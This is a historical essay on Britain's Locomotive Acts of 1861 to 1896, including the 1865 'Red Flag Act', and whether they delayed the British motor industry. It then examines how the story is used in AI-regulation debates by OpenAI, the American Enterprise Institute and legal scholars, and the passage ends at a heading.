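# The Red Flag Act as a warning against regulating technology too early

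## What the law required and why Parliament passed it, 1861 to 1896

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on public roads. According to the usual account, this Red Flag Act stifled the motor car in Britain and let other countries take the lead in the industry. Opponents of early regulation of artificial intelligence now cite the story as a warning about what fearful lawmakers do to a new technology.

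The Red Flag Act, officially the Locomotives Act 1865, was the second of five Acts on self-propelled vehicles on public roads, passed in 1861, 1865, 1878, 1896 and 1898. Parliament passed the first three before anyone had built a practical motor car. They dealt with traction engines, which were heavy, slow steam engines that moved themselves along roads and hauled loads, drove farm machinery or pulled ploughs across fields by steel rope. Contractors owned many of these engines and took them from farm to farm. Horses could pull the engines along the road, but there was little reason to use them when the engines could move themselves.

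Engines were also attractive for hauling heavy loads. In an 1865 House of Lords speech recorded in Hansard, the Earl of Caithness, who had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats, said that haulage by engine cost a tenth as much as haulage by horse. He said one engine could draw forty tons, which would take thirty or forty horses stretched over a quarter of a mile. But the engines were smoky, loud and up to eight feet wide, and they shared narrow lanes with horses that had never seen one.

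### The Act of 1861

Parliament's first rules look lenient compared with those that came next. The Act of 1861 required a crew of two for each engine and set speed limits of 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. But Section 5 let the Home Secretary prohibit or restrict engines in any district where the local authorities reported danger, and this power led to the next Act.

Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons on 26 April 1865 how he had used his power to restrict road engines (Hansard). When residents complained and the local magistrates backed them, the county's chief constable looked into the facts. Grey then confined the engines in that district to certain hours, generally from ten or eleven at night until six or seven in the morning. He insisted that he had never banned them anywhere. He pointed to fatal accidents and to how formidable the engines were in narrow lanes,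 but accepted that farmers and engine owners had a reasonable complaint, since the engines had to move constantly between farms.

A night-only order came close to a ban for anyone who farmed by steam. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, told the Lords he would have to give up using his engines if he were restricted to the hours between midnight and six, because it was so difficult to get a machine into a field in the dark.

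### The bill of 1865

On 9 March 1865, Edward Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay brought in a bill which, according to Hansard, was for the further regulation of locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". Under the bill, engines would go more slowly and take a third man, who would walk in front. In return, the Home Secretary would lose the power to issue orders against them.

The Earl of Hardwicke, who presented the bill to the Lords, said that appeals to the Home Secretary had become so frequent that "a valuable mode of traction was now almost entirely put a stop to". Some weeks earlier, Grey had given the Commons a milder and more exact account, saying that several districts had restricted hours but that there were no prohibitions. Hardwicke was arguing for the bill and probably overstated the problem, though Kinnaird's experience suggests he exaggerated less than those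 facts alone imply.

The bill also raised the limits above which an engine needed special permission, from seven feet wide or twelve tons under the 1861 Act to nine feet or fourteen tons. Another clause let ploughing engines work within twenty-five yards of a road. One member pointed out that without this clause, farmers would have to leave a strip of that width unploughed in every field beside a highway.

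The Commons spent much of its time on the man who would walk in front of the locomotive. Holland wanted him on foot so that he would keep a proper lookout, and Sir Baldwin Leighton suspected he would chat to the driver for the whole journey unless the law sent him ahead. Members found it harder to agree on how far ahead he should be. Sir John Shelley thought a man a hundred yards off would be too far away to be useful, and moved to change "not less" than sixty yards to "not more". The Commons agreed by 90 votes to 32. Members then rejected, by 73 to 35, an amendment to raise the distance to a hundred yards for the sake of carriages coming fast down narrow lanes. They also accepted Grey's proviso that nothing in the clause would stop an injured person from suing the owner for damages.

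Members disagreed about how dangerous the engines were. Wykeham Martin reported that locomotives had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and he had a certificate from the municipal authorities confirming this. Others worried more about the cost of repairs than about horses. At the bill's final Commons reading on 15 May, Greenwood tried to stop it, arguing, according to Hansard, that ordinary roads were too narrow and too weak for such machines. He failed, and the bill went to the Lords.

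In the House of Lords, the main criticism was that the bill was too lax. The Earl of Carnarvon complained that it would "remove some of the most valuable restrictions and safeguards" in the existing law, chiefly the Home Secretary's power to act against dangerous engines. He also pointed out that Shelley's amendment required a man to walk "not more" than sixty yards ahead, so he could walk five yards ahead and be useless. Viscount Melville had considered moving to reject the bill. Hardwicke gave way and let the House send it to a select committee, a small group of peers who would go through the text.

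The Act became law on 5 July 1865, the date on the Canal & River Trust's copy of *An Act for further regulating the use of Locomotives*. Its rules were stricter than those the two Houses had debated. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints the main clauses. At least three people had to work each engine, with a fourth if it pulled more than two waggons. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards in front, "carry a Red Flag constantly displayed", warn riders, and help horses past. The driver could never sound the whistle and had to stop whenever anyone with a horse raised a hand. The speed limits fell to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns.

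No one mentioned a flag in either of the 1865 debates on the bill's details. Carnarvon understood that the man in front would signal with his hand. He was also still attacking the words "not more", so both the flag and the return to "not less" must have entered the text after he spoke, most likely in the select committee. If so, the rule that gave the Act its nickname was a late addition by peers who thought the bill too weak, and the farming members who had started the bill never asked for it.

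The clause applied to any locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". In 1865 these were traction engines and a few private steam carriages, but by 1895 the wording also covered petrol and electric cars.

### The claim about railways and coaches

The debates contain little evidence for the common claim that the Act was the work of railway companies and coach owners who wanted to kill a competitor. The bill's promoters spoke for agriculture, and several speakers who doubted its details still praised it on that ground. Its opponents talked about frightened horses, narrow lanes and the burden on ratepayers. Railways came up mainly as a comparison. Caithness, for example, said that lines often ran beside a road for fifty or sixty miles and that he had never known the trains to frighten the horses.

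On 12 June, according to Hansard, Kinnaird objected that the names for the select committee had been chosen unfairly and that this looked like an attempt to defeat the bill "by a side-wind". His protest is the closest thing to a hint of intrigue, but the list included Hardwicke and Caithness, who supported the bill, as well as Carnarvon and Melville, who did not, and the House added four more peers the next day.

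Engine makers are the organised interest that does appear in the later record. In the Commons debate of 20 June 1877 (Hansard), one member noted that twelve of the fifteen witnesses before an 1873 select committee on road locomotives had an interest in making or promoting the machines. In 1878 the minister in charge of a new bill said he had been in touch with makers and users for two years and had settled its terms with care.

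The railway story may partly come from an older dispute. A speaker in 1877 recalled a steam carriage that had carried passengers out of Glasgow in 1834 or 1835. The trustees of the road raised its tolls, then covered the road with broken stone that shattered its wheels daily, until the boiler burst and killed the passengers. This was sabotage of a rival form of transport, but the road trustees were responsible, and it happened about thirty years before the Red Flag Act.

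Hansard records what members said in the chamber, so it is a poor source for detecting lobbying. It does not show who wrote to ministers, which peers held railway shares, or what happened in the select committee where the flag requirement probably appeared. Railway or coaching interests may well have encouraged some of the opposition. But anyone claiming that they wrote the Act needs evidence from outside the chamber, and must also explain why farmers and engine owners were the ones asking for a bill.

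### A temporary law

The Red Flag Act was also temporary. It had what is now called a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The first expiry date may have been 1 September 1867, though the debates neither confirm nor contradict this. The Act certainly needed renewing. In Hansard for 20 June 1871, Earl Grey, speaking for a bill to replace it, hoped that if the new bill failed the House "would refuse to renew the existing Act". The committee of 1873 recommended a single, permanent consolidated law, and in 1877 a member complained about the government "going on year after year", passing what amounted to an Act of indemnity for the engines.

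Section 33 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* also suggests that the 1865 Act could lapse, because it kept the 1878 Act's rules on locomotives alive only for as long as the 1865 Act "continues in force". Parliament prevented the lapse with Expiring Laws Continuance Acts, which extended many temporary statutes at once. Hansard's index lists the Red Flag Act in debates on such bills in 1897, 1902 and 1912, and in a 1922 debate on Acts "to be continued temporarily".

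So Parliament had regular chances to let the Act expire, and renewed it each time. Letting it expire would have been awkward, because the 1865 Act had repealed sections 5, 9, 11 and 15 of the *Locomotive Act 1861*, including the older rules on crews and speed, which left no obvious rules to fall back on. Ministers who disliked the flag still needed a new bill, and it took thirteen years to find time for one.

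### The end of the flag

Complaints that the flag defeated its own purpose began early. In 1871 Earl Grey supported a bill from the Earl of Dunmore that would have ended the requirement for a man with a flag and doubled the speed limits. Dunmore called the flagman "a positive nuisance" because he frightened horses that might otherwise have passed the engine quietly. He thought the slow pace made matters worse because steam built up in the boiler and escaped loudly. The Earl of Morley agreed about the flag but wanted the bill to go to a committee. The bill never became law.

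Colonel Chaplin tried again in 1877. He told the Commons that the flag was useless as a precaution and, on the evidence given in 1873, frightened horses considerably. One member replied that the man carrying the flag displayed it as a signal to people approaching and did not wave it as they passed. Another did not object to a flag but said that it had often dwindled to a coloured rag on a little stick. He scorned Chaplin's substitute, a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters.

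Most of that debate was about money. Turnpike tolls, which had made engine owners pay towards the roads they used, were disappearing, leaving ratepayers with the cost. A member cited one road whose upkeep had risen from £23 to £119 a mile after a locomotive began to use it. The government said it had its own bill ready but could not introduce it until Parliament had reformed the highway authorities, and Chaplin withdrew.

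The reform came the next summer, in a general highways bill. George Sclater-Booth, the minister responsible, said members all agreed on dropping the flag, which "did more harm than good". Colonel Beaumont wanted to remove the third man too. He said the man's duty seemed to be "to frighten the horses first and render assistance afterwards" (Hansard, 9 July 1878). At that stage the bill kept a third man but let him walk beside the engine. Beresford Hope thought this foolish, since a man at the side could only rescue a carriage already in trouble, and asked that riders at least have "their protecting angel walking on in front". The Commons kept the clause by 185 votes to 76, but the final text, dated 16 August 1878, gave Hope's side some of what it wanted by putting the man at least twenty yards ahead, on foot and without a flag.

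That change applied to England. The speed limits of 4 and 2 mph stayed. County authorities could now close their roads to engines for up to eight consecutive hours a day, regulate their use on any highway, and charge up to £10 a year for a licence, from which purely agricultural engines were exempt. Some counties used byelaws to keep the red flag, though the Act apparently did not allow this, and West Sussex required a second flag behind the vehicle.

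The national requirement to carry a red flag lasted thirteen years in England and ended before the motor car arrived. A motorist in the early 1890s still needed a crew of three, with one person walking twenty yards in front, and had to obey a walking-pace speed limit and county rules that could change at each boundary.

### Light locomotives

By the mid-1890s both parties in government were willing to exempt motor vehicles. A first bill came before the Commons in 1895 and failed. Hansard's index to the *Locomotives Act 1861* debates has an entry for 17 June 1895, headed "Locomotives on Highways", that probably refers to this bill. The next government introduced its own bill in 1896. Both bills began with a weight limit of two tons. The Lords doubled it to four, which alarmed the county councils because they had to repair the roads.

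Henry Chaplin, President of the Local Government Board, moved the second reading in the Commons on 30 June 1896. Listing the restrictions he meant to lift, he described a man walking at least twenty yards ahead of the vehicle, "waving a red flag in his hand". The twenty yards came from the Act of 1878, but the flag came from the Act of 1865, and Parliament had removed it in 1878. Hansard records no one correcting him. He may have had the county byelaws in mind, or he may have believed that English law still required the flag.

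The Locomotives on Highways Act became law on 14 August 1896. vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* gives the terms. The Act created a class of light locomotives, which had to weigh under three tons unladen, draw no more than one other vehicle, and emit no smoke or visible vapour except by accident. The earlier restrictions on locomotives no longer applied to them, so they did not need a third attendant or a person walking ahead, and the law treated them as carriages. Each had to carry a bell or other means of warning, and a lamp after dark. The Act set a speed limit of 14 mph but let the Local Government Board lower it, and the Board soon reduced it to 12 mph. Councils could still keep light locomotives off weak bridges, and the Board could restrict their use for haulage in crowded streets.

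The 1896 Act did not help traction engines, which usually weighed about ten tons, far above its three-ton limit. *traction engine usage* (2021) reprints a press report of the Earl of Ancaster's evidence to a Commons committee on traction engines. The earl, who had used the engines on his Lincolnshire and Rutland estates for twenty years, said the law still kept him from using them as much as he wished.

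## Did the law hold back the British motor industry?

Britain had no car manufacturer in 1895 and perhaps six cars, according to the magazine Autocar. This put the country a decade behind France and Germany. Historians agree that Britain started late but disagree about how much of the delay to blame on the Locomotive Acts and how much on British engineers, investors and patent dealers.

### The prosecutions of Knight and Arnold

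The case against the law starts with its definition of a locomotive. Lord Harris, who took the 1896 bill through the Lords, said the courts had applied the Acts to any vehicle not moved by a horse or a man's legs (Hansard, 23 April 1896). Even a motor tricycle needed three attendants, one of them walking ahead. He said it was "obviously impossible for light locomotives to be manufactured and used" on those terms.

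In October 1895, police in Farnham, Surrey, stopped a three-wheeled petrol car designed by John Henry Knight, an engineer and landowner in the town. The car weighed under five hundredweight (about 250 kg). The National Motor Museum's *An 1895 Knight veteran car* credits a local engineer, George Parfitt, with building it for Knight. It had covered about 150 miles on public roads before the police stopped it, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry.

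Knight recalled in *John Henry Knight* (1909) that he received two summonses, one for having no licence and one for having no red flag carried in front. The second is odd, since Parliament had dropped the flag requirement in 1878. The Independent's *Happy birthday to the oldest offence in the book* (1995) gives the charges as having no licence and driving during prohibited hours. Knight was writing fourteen years later and may have misremembered, though a county byelaw could also explain the flag. In court, the county council's barrister stressed the danger of a machine driven by explosions. Knight replied that Parliament had never thought of such light vehicles when it passed the Acts, and that every country in Europe except Russia and Turkey allowed them. The magistrates fined him half a crown on each summons, or about 30 shillings in total with costs.

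Knight then confined the car to a farm road 700 yards long. One morning he saw a policeman hide behind a bush nearby, and had his driver and gardener push the car home.

Walter Arnold owned traction engines and imported Benz cars at East Peckham in Kent. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) recounts that on 20 January 1896 a constable saw Arnold's Benz pass his cottage window at about 8 mph, and caught up with it half an hour later. A newspaper report reprinted in Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* lists four offences: too few attendants and nobody walking ahead, no owner's name on the vehicle, a speed above 2 mph, and no county licence. Arnold's lawyer argued that the Act was never meant for horseless carriages and that the Local Government Board had admitted this. The IET's *The not quite so fast and the furious* quotes the magistrates as replying that it was not for them "to inquire into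 future legislation". According to Motor Sport, Arnold's fines and costs came to £4 6s.

That same month, the Glasgow police charged another car dealer, George Johnston, with driving through the city centre during hours when locomotives were banned. Snopes, following the *Glasgow Herald*, reports that he was fined 2s 6d. The IET's article says he was acquitted, but the newspaper report is better evidence.

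These penalties were small for anyone who could afford a car, which one MP priced at £250. But few people would spend that much on a vehicle they could not legally drive faster than walking pace. The strongest argument against the law is therefore about its effect on sales more than on invention.

Ministers and their critics argued at the time that the law had held the industry back. Henry Chaplin, moving the 1896 bill in the Commons, said he had heard that foreigners held all the chief patents for these vehicles, and he predicted "quite possibly an enormous trade" once the law changed (Hansard, 30 June 1896). A. J. Mundella, who chaired a parliamentary committee on petroleum, said "We had handicapped ourselves by legislation too much already", and blamed legislation for Britain's backwardness in electricity and the telephone as well. Both men wanted the bill passed, so they had reason to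 stress the harm. The patents are also weaker evidence than Chaplin made them sound, because foreigners would have invented first whether British law had discouraged inventors or German engineers had simply been ahead.

The law forced Knight off the public road for a few months, but most of his difficulties were mechanical. The drive belts slipped, the carburettor failed in cold weather, the cooling water got very hot after six or eight miles, and a tyre once came off and hit him on the shoulder. He went back to the roads in the spring of 1896, while the old law still applied, and kept away from towns. In August 1898, after almost two years of being free to drive, he set his car aside and bought a Benz.

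### How long the law applied to cars

The 1896 Act came into force on 14 November 1896, when the Red Flag Act was 31 years old. For the first two decades there were no cars for the Red Flag Act to restrict. Historians generally accept that Karl Benz ran the first practical motor car in 1886 (Foreman-Peck, 2019, *An American and European Technological Difference*). England's national flag requirement had ended about eight years earlier, though the other restrictions remained.

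Sources disagree about when the first car reached Britain. The Buchanan Report's *Growth of motor traffic* (1963), part of a government study of traffic in towns, names a Benz three-wheeler imported in 1888. The Science Museum Group's *Motor car* names a French Panhard belonging to Evelyn Ellis, which made its first journey, of 56 miles, on 5 July 1895. The choice of date makes a large difference to the number of years that cars in Britain were subject to the law.

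| Starting point | Date | Time until the 1896 Act took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Red Flag Act | July 1865 | 31 years |
| End of the national flag rule in England | August 1878 | 18 years |
| Benz's first practical car | 1886 | about 10 years |
| First car in Britain (The Buchanan Report) | 1888 | about 8 years |
| First car in Britain (Science Museum Group) | July 1895 | 16 months |
| Police stop Knight's car | October 1895 | 13 months |

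So the law could have affected cars for ten years at most, and the car business for probably nearer five. The French firm Panhard et Levassor settled on its standard front-engine layout in 1891. Foreman-Peck reports that by 1893 Levassor had sold cars to six doctors, five travelling salesmen and three insurance agents. A British company with the same ambitions would have lost the years from about 1891 to 1896. This fits the Buchanan Report's judgement that the Acts kept the car from taking root "for a few years".

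The prosecutions all fall in the last thirteen months or so, but they do not measure the law's whole effect. An engineer who knew the law in 1889 might have decided not to build a car, and no court would have recorded that decision. Nicholson (1982) writes in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93* that around 1890 few people could see a future for cars in Britain, although cars were already running in unprecedented numbers in France and Germany. Some people in Britain built them anyway. Grace's Guide lists Edward Butler's Petrol-Cycle of 1888, vehicles by Frederick Bremer and James Roots in 1892, and Charles Santler's conversion of an older vehicle in 1894. None of these led to an industry. Butler spent years making his machine reliable and lacked the capital to manufacture it. A more lenient road law would have solved neither problem, though it might have made investors easier to find.

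### Steam carriages before and after 1865

Some writers make a much larger claim. The Independent (2015) quotes one who said that the Red Flag Act all but ended new work on self-propelled road vehicles in Britain for more than 25 years. For most of that time, powered road vehicles ran on steam, so the claim depends on what happened to them.

Britain had gained and lost a generation of steam coaches long before 1865. In the early 1830s Sir Charles Dance ran a service between Cheltenham and Gloucester four times a day, using three carriages designed by the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney. In an 1836 book quoted by Grace's Guide, Francis Maceroni, who favoured steam, accused coach proprietors, country gentlemen and magistrates of conspiring to destroy it by getting Parliament to approve heavy tolls. Gurney had made a similar complaint in an 1834 petition. According to Hansard, his sponsor told the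 Commons when it was presented that the tolls were "amounting to prohibition". The turnpike trusts, which ran the toll roads, charged these tolls, but Parliament had authorised them in local road bills.

The law therefore did hamper steam coaches, but tolls may not have caused their failure. The historian Evans, summarising Nicholson's research, reports that tolls were punitive around 1831 but that the problem diminished within a few years and never affected many major routes. Inventors also kept building coaches. Local Transport History's *The Steam Bus 1833-1923* describes a twelve-seat coach, built in 1839 by Frank Hills of Deptford, that went to Brighton and back in a day, at twice the speed of a stagecoach and half the expense. The same account says that the movement had lost impetus by 1840 and blames the tolls. *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism*, a paper on steam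 cars and stagecoaches, uses evidence partly from Dance's service to address a question earlier writers had neglected, whether steam was actually the cheaper way to travel. If steam coaches could not beat horses on cost, they would have struggled even without tolls, and by then they also had to compete with the railways.

The steam coaches had died out a quarter of a century before the Red Flag Act, so the Act did not cause their failure. The Act of 1861 had helped their successors. According to Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, it ended discriminatory tolls on steam, and the number of road steamers of all sorts then grew faster.

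The Red Flag Act restricted these vehicles four years later, and the restrictions lasted the full 31 years. Traction engines were restricted for even longer because the 1896 Act did not free them. Magistrates enforced the speed limits. In April 1895 the Mexborough and Swinton Times' *Breach of the Locomotive Act* reported that a traction engine driver in Doncaster had to pay ten shillings and costs for doing 3½ mph in a 2 mph area. Local authorities could also close bridges to engines under the 1878 Act, and Commercial Motor's *Highway bridges* complains that councils needed little persuading to do so and that owners could not appeal to a higher authority.

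Heavy steam vehicles survived all this, since an engine hauling forty tons of goods can be profitable at 4 mph. Foreman-Peck puts the number of traction engines in use in Britain at perhaps 8,000 around 1900, and notes that British steam lorries flourished long after steam cars had disappeared.

Light steam carriages could not work well within the Act's speed limits, because people bought them for speed. Knight built one in 1868 that carried three passengers at 8 mph, twice the legal limit on country roads. He ran it for three or four years, mostly in the early morning to avoid traffic, and sold it after frequent breakdowns. If the Act prevented a whole line of development in Britain, it was probably that of light steam carriages. Without the Act, British engineers might have spent the 1870s learning to make light vehicles with good steering, brakes and springs, and then put petrol engines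 in them.

The problem with this theory is that the technology for light steam cars was not ready in the 1870s. Foreman-Peck considers the flash boiler, which turned water into steam almost instantly in very hot tubes, essential to their success, and the Frenchman Léon Serpollet did not patent his version until 1887. Americans bought 5,200 Locomobile steam cars between 1899 and 1903, so there was a market once the technology was ready. However, the surviving evidence cannot rule out that British inventors would have developed the flash boiler sooner if they had been able to test carriages freely.

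### Lawson's patents and other explanations

Foreman-Peck's view falls between the two sides. He writes that safety legislation, and then patents, repressed the early British industry, leaving much of the market to French imports. By safety legislation he means an 1879 law on storing petroleum as well as the Locomotive Acts, so he does not blame the Locomotive Acts alone for the early delay.

The patents belonged to Harry Lawson, a company promoter from the Coventry bicycle trade. Autocar reports that he made a huge fortune by launching overvalued companies, which paid spectacular dividends for a couple of years and then usually collapsed. He and the financier Terah Hooley formed the British Motor Syndicate in July 1895 with £150,000 of capital, according to Jaguar Heritage's *Henry John Lawson*. The syndicate bought the British rights to the leading Continental designs, including Daimler's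 engines and, as Veteran Car Run records, the tricycles of Bollée and De Dion. Anyone who wanted to make such a vehicle in Britain would then have to pay Lawson for permission.

Lawson also campaigned against the Red Flag Act. According to Grace's Guide, he and the engineer Frederick Simms founded the Motor Car Club in 1895 partly to lobby Parliament to remove the Act. He had a financial interest in opening the roads, since his patents would be worth little while hardly anyone could use a car.

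In May 1896 he floated the Great Horseless Carriage Company with £750,000 of capital and put £500,000 of it into his own syndicate. The figures come from Veteran Car Run's summary of a paper that the motorist John Scott-Montagu read to the Automobile Club in February 1900. Montagu said that almost everyone in motoring by then knew the patents to be "of little or no value". He blamed unsound finance and a lack of practical motorists on boards of directors for holding back British manufacture.

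Worthless patents can do harm as long as people believe in them or fear a lawsuit. Foreman-Peck gives the example of Herbert Austin, later one of Britain's largest car makers, who abandoned an early design at the Wolseley company because of Lawson's patent. The threat of having to pay Lawson ended in 1901, about five years after the roads opened to cars. The Locomotive Acts had held up the car business for roughly as long before that. Lawson's patents hurt British makers much more than British motorists, because French cars still came into the country in large numbers. By 1902 at least nine in ten cars on British roads had internal combustion engines.

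Historians disagree about whether the law held back the industry. Foreman-Peck cites Noble and Mackenzie Junner's 1946 history for the view that it did, and S. B. Saul's 1962 article on the industry before 1914 for the view that it did not. The motor industry's trade association published the 1946 book, and manufacturers had an interest in blaming Parliament.

Sceptics have other explanations for the slow start. Britain had cheap coal and excellent steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to work on petrol engines. Its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of car making. Car makers cared more about individual craftsmanship and technical quality than about efficient production or what buyers wanted.

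The point about coal is less persuasive for cars than for lorries. Light steam cars burned petrol or paraffin, and British buyers overwhelmingly chose internal combustion once they could choose freely. Coal may help explain what British engineers were good at, but not what the market demanded. The absence of the big firms is a better explanation, though a board that declined to build cars in 1893 might have been either complacent or deterred by the Locomotive Acts. Neglect of production methods is a good explanation for why British firms fell behind after 1900, but it does little to explain why there were hardly any before 1896.

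### France, Germany and the United States

Restrictive law was not enough to prevent a car industry in Germany. Officials there thought the railways were adequate and restricted road vehicles. Steam vehicles had to pass prohibitively expensive annual safety checks, and the city council in Mainz refused to let a company run motor cabs. Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles in 1900, but Benz made 600 cars that year with 800 workers in Mannheim.

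Foreman-Peck attributes this to the close links between western European markets. Benz could sell abroad the cars that Germans did not buy, and the centre of development moved to France, which had good roads and could export to Britain without a tariff. French officials were not especially welcoming either. When the Prefect of Paris tried to stop the Paris–Amsterdam race, the organisers started earlier. But French law did not prevent road testing, and French firms led the world in output by 1900.

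| Maker or country | Cars made in 1900 |
|---|---|
| De Dion-Bouton (France) | 1,200 |
| Panhard et Levassor (France) | more than 700 |
| Benz (Germany) | 600 |
| Peugeot (France) | perhaps 500 |
| United States, internal combustion | 936 |
| United States, steam | 1,681 |
| United States, electric | 1,575 |

The United States was slow to start making petrol cars, and at first De Dion-Bouton alone made more of them than the whole country. Britain's red flag had nothing to do with this slow start, which Foreman-Peck attributes to cheap fuel that favoured steam, a 45% tariff and poor contact between engineers. American factories made 18,699 internal combustion cars in 1904 and 120,393 in 1909. The huge American lead dates from those years, well after Britain had freed light vehicles from the Locomotive Acts, so the Acts are a poor explanation for it.

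The German comparison does not show that British law was harmless, however. Benz could demonstrate his cars on the streets of Mannheim, where there were quite a number of them, but Arnold could not legally do the same in Kent at more than 4 mph. An integrated market also helped the countries where the industry was already established. Development that British law discouraged could move to Paris, and buyers in London could import the resulting cars. This helped the car progress in Europe but hurt would-be manufacturers in Coventry.

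Britain took to cars quickly once Parliament relaxed the law. The Buchanan Report counts nearly 400,000 motor vehicles in use by the outbreak of war in 1914, including motorcycles, buses and lorries. Several British makes, including Wolseley, Humber and Maudslay, finished the Automobile Club's 650-mile trial in 1902. So the law did no permanent damage to demand, and it did not prevent a native industry from forming within six years. Most likely, it delayed the start of British car making by about five years, while French firms were gaining experience and customers. The value of that early lead is harder to judge, because the vehicle count includes imports and is a poor measure of British production.

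Annual output figures for British firms would help to show whether the road law or Lawson's patents held the industry back more. Production should have risen sharply from 1897 if the law was the main obstacle, or after 1901 if the patents mattered more. Foreman-Peck found no European production data comparable to the American census, so a historian would have to assemble the figures from company order books. The minutes of large engineering firms from before 1896 could also show whether directors considered making cars and why they decided against it.

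Licence fees and closing hours could differ between counties, which allows another test. If the law deterred inventors, more of them should have been at work in the lenient counties than in the strict ones. For steam, the useful comparison would be between British and French patents for light road vehicles in the twenty years after 1865, before petrol cars were on sale.

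## The argument from the Red Flag Act to AI regulation

Politicians were drawing a general lesson from the Locomotive Acts before Parliament had finished relaxing them. In the June 1896 debate recorded in Hansard, A. J. Mundella cited both the road laws and the legislation he blamed for Britain's backwardness in electricity and the telephone as examples of the same national habit.

Mundella still wanted rules for cars. He had watched them run without accidents in the south and west of France, and he asked for a uniform system of regulation so that the British industry would have "a fair chance". He also urged members not to fix speeds or wheel widths in the statute, so that officials could adapt them "according to the development of the invention". H. C. F. Luttrell agreed that the powers should be flexible, because the bill was tentative. Henry Hobhouse was more cautious and preferred a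 speed limit in the Act itself and a lower weight limit, so that experiments could start on a small scale.

Mundella was only partly right about electricity. The Lighting Act of 1882 let a local authority buy out a private supplier after 21 years for the second-hand value of its equipment. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) find that this rule inhibited investment, and that a wave of companies raised money once Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. But some suppliers avoided the Act by stringing their wires over rooftops, and Kennedy and Delargy mainly blame the 1882 collapse of Britain's leading electrical engineering company, whose directors had paid out its cash to shareholders and themselves.

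### The story in AI policy

Writers on AI have used the Red Flag Act to argue both for and against regulation. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, took it as a model in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). He proposed a law requiring any autonomous system to identify itself at the start of an interaction, so that nobody would mistake it for a human. He borrowed the flag's purpose of warning people but not the Act's speed limit.

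More often the Act appears in the parable, in which early regulation stifles a new technology and other countries take over the industry. OpenAI (2025) told this parable in an "Economic Blueprint" for US policy. In its version, regulation "stunted" the British car industry by requiring a flag bearer to walk ahead of every car, while American officials supported the switch from horses, built better roads and made their country the centre of car making. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, drew the comparison in his foreword, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI 'Blueprint' Calls on US to 'Act Big' on AI*.

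OpenAI used the story to argue for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In its full blueprint, *AI in America*, OpenAI credited the federal government with helping the car industry by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules", and asked it to do the same for the most advanced AI models. OpenAI also accepted that developers should follow "clear, common-sense standards", as drivers do. This is close to what Mundella wanted in 1896, a single national system that gave the industry room to grow.

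The comparison had critics. In *Make a wish*, the German technology site heise online pointed out that the Red Flag Act applied only in the UK, and suggested that German car makers might disagree about which country was the heart of the industry. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mocked the idea that regulating OpenAI would be like putting a man with a flag in front of every car. He also complained that the blueprint reached its policy proposals without mentioning even the possibility of downside risk.

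Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, uses the Act to argue against the precautionary principle, which calls for caution with an innovation while its effects are uncertain. In AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), Howell argues that precautions reflect the dangers regulators already know. When a new machine puzzles them, they substitute a familiar problem that they know how to solve. Officials knew that runaway horses hurt people, so they slowed the car down and sent a man ahead of it, although a trained driver had more control over a car than over a horse. The flag also gave the public a false sense of security. Howell suspects that AI regulators are making the same mistake when they rely on risk-management tools, which depend on someone already being able to identify and measure the risks. The article adds that the flag did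 nothing about carbon emissions, which people now see as the car's gravest danger.

A later article, AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), develops the same idea with a second example. The European Union regulated broadband as if it were an old telephone monopoly, which deterred companies from building rival fibre and cable networks. The article warns that lawmakers may likewise treat generative AI as if it were older, more predictable data-processing software. It recommends learning from experience rather than rushing to regulate.

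The debates of 1865 do not support this account of how Parliament reasoned. Members worried much more about horses bolting at the sight of an engine than about an engine running away, and the man with the flag had to help horses past. Frightened horses were a real hazard of the new machine, so Parliament was not confusing a new risk with an old one. The 2025 article also states, without giving accident figures, that many more people were harmed after 1896 because the flag had kept them from learning about fast vehicles. But by 1896 England had had no national flag rule for eighteen years, and hardly anyone had seen a car.

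*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, applies the story to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their largest models and be able to shut them down. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The article warns that if regulators restrict a technology too heavily and too early, they may do more damage than the technology would have.

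The Red Flag Act covered machines that its drafters had never imagined, but the article's evidence about the bill points to the opposite danger. Training costs were falling fast. In one projection in the article, the cost of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model drops from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. State officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but they could not have lowered the dollar threshold, so a growing number of powerful models would have escaped the bill.

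*Boiler Wrecks* also supports regulation. It compares the Red Flag Act with American steamboat law, where Congress did too little. An Act of 1838 required inspections without defining what was safe, and a stricter Act of 1852 left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865, ten weeks before the Red Flag Act became law, a boiler explosion on the overloaded steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871. The article concludes that AI regulation needs technical expertise, independent oversight and regular updating.

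Two Korean examples use the story differently. Park (2023), a law professor at Seoul National University, writes in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* that cars "survived" precautionary laws like the 1865 Act and then found a place in the legal system through liability, insurance and safety rules. Park does not claim that Britain lost an industry. The paper argues for tailoring AI rules to each use, and against the EU's approach of applying one package of requirements to all high-risk systems. *Not a Single Line Was Correct from ChatGPT*, a February 2023 column in Asia Business Daily, blames the Act for Britain's loss of leadership in cars to France, Germany and the United States. It predicts that South Korea's attitude to data regulation will decide whether it follows Britain or the countries that took the lead.

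### The premises of the parable

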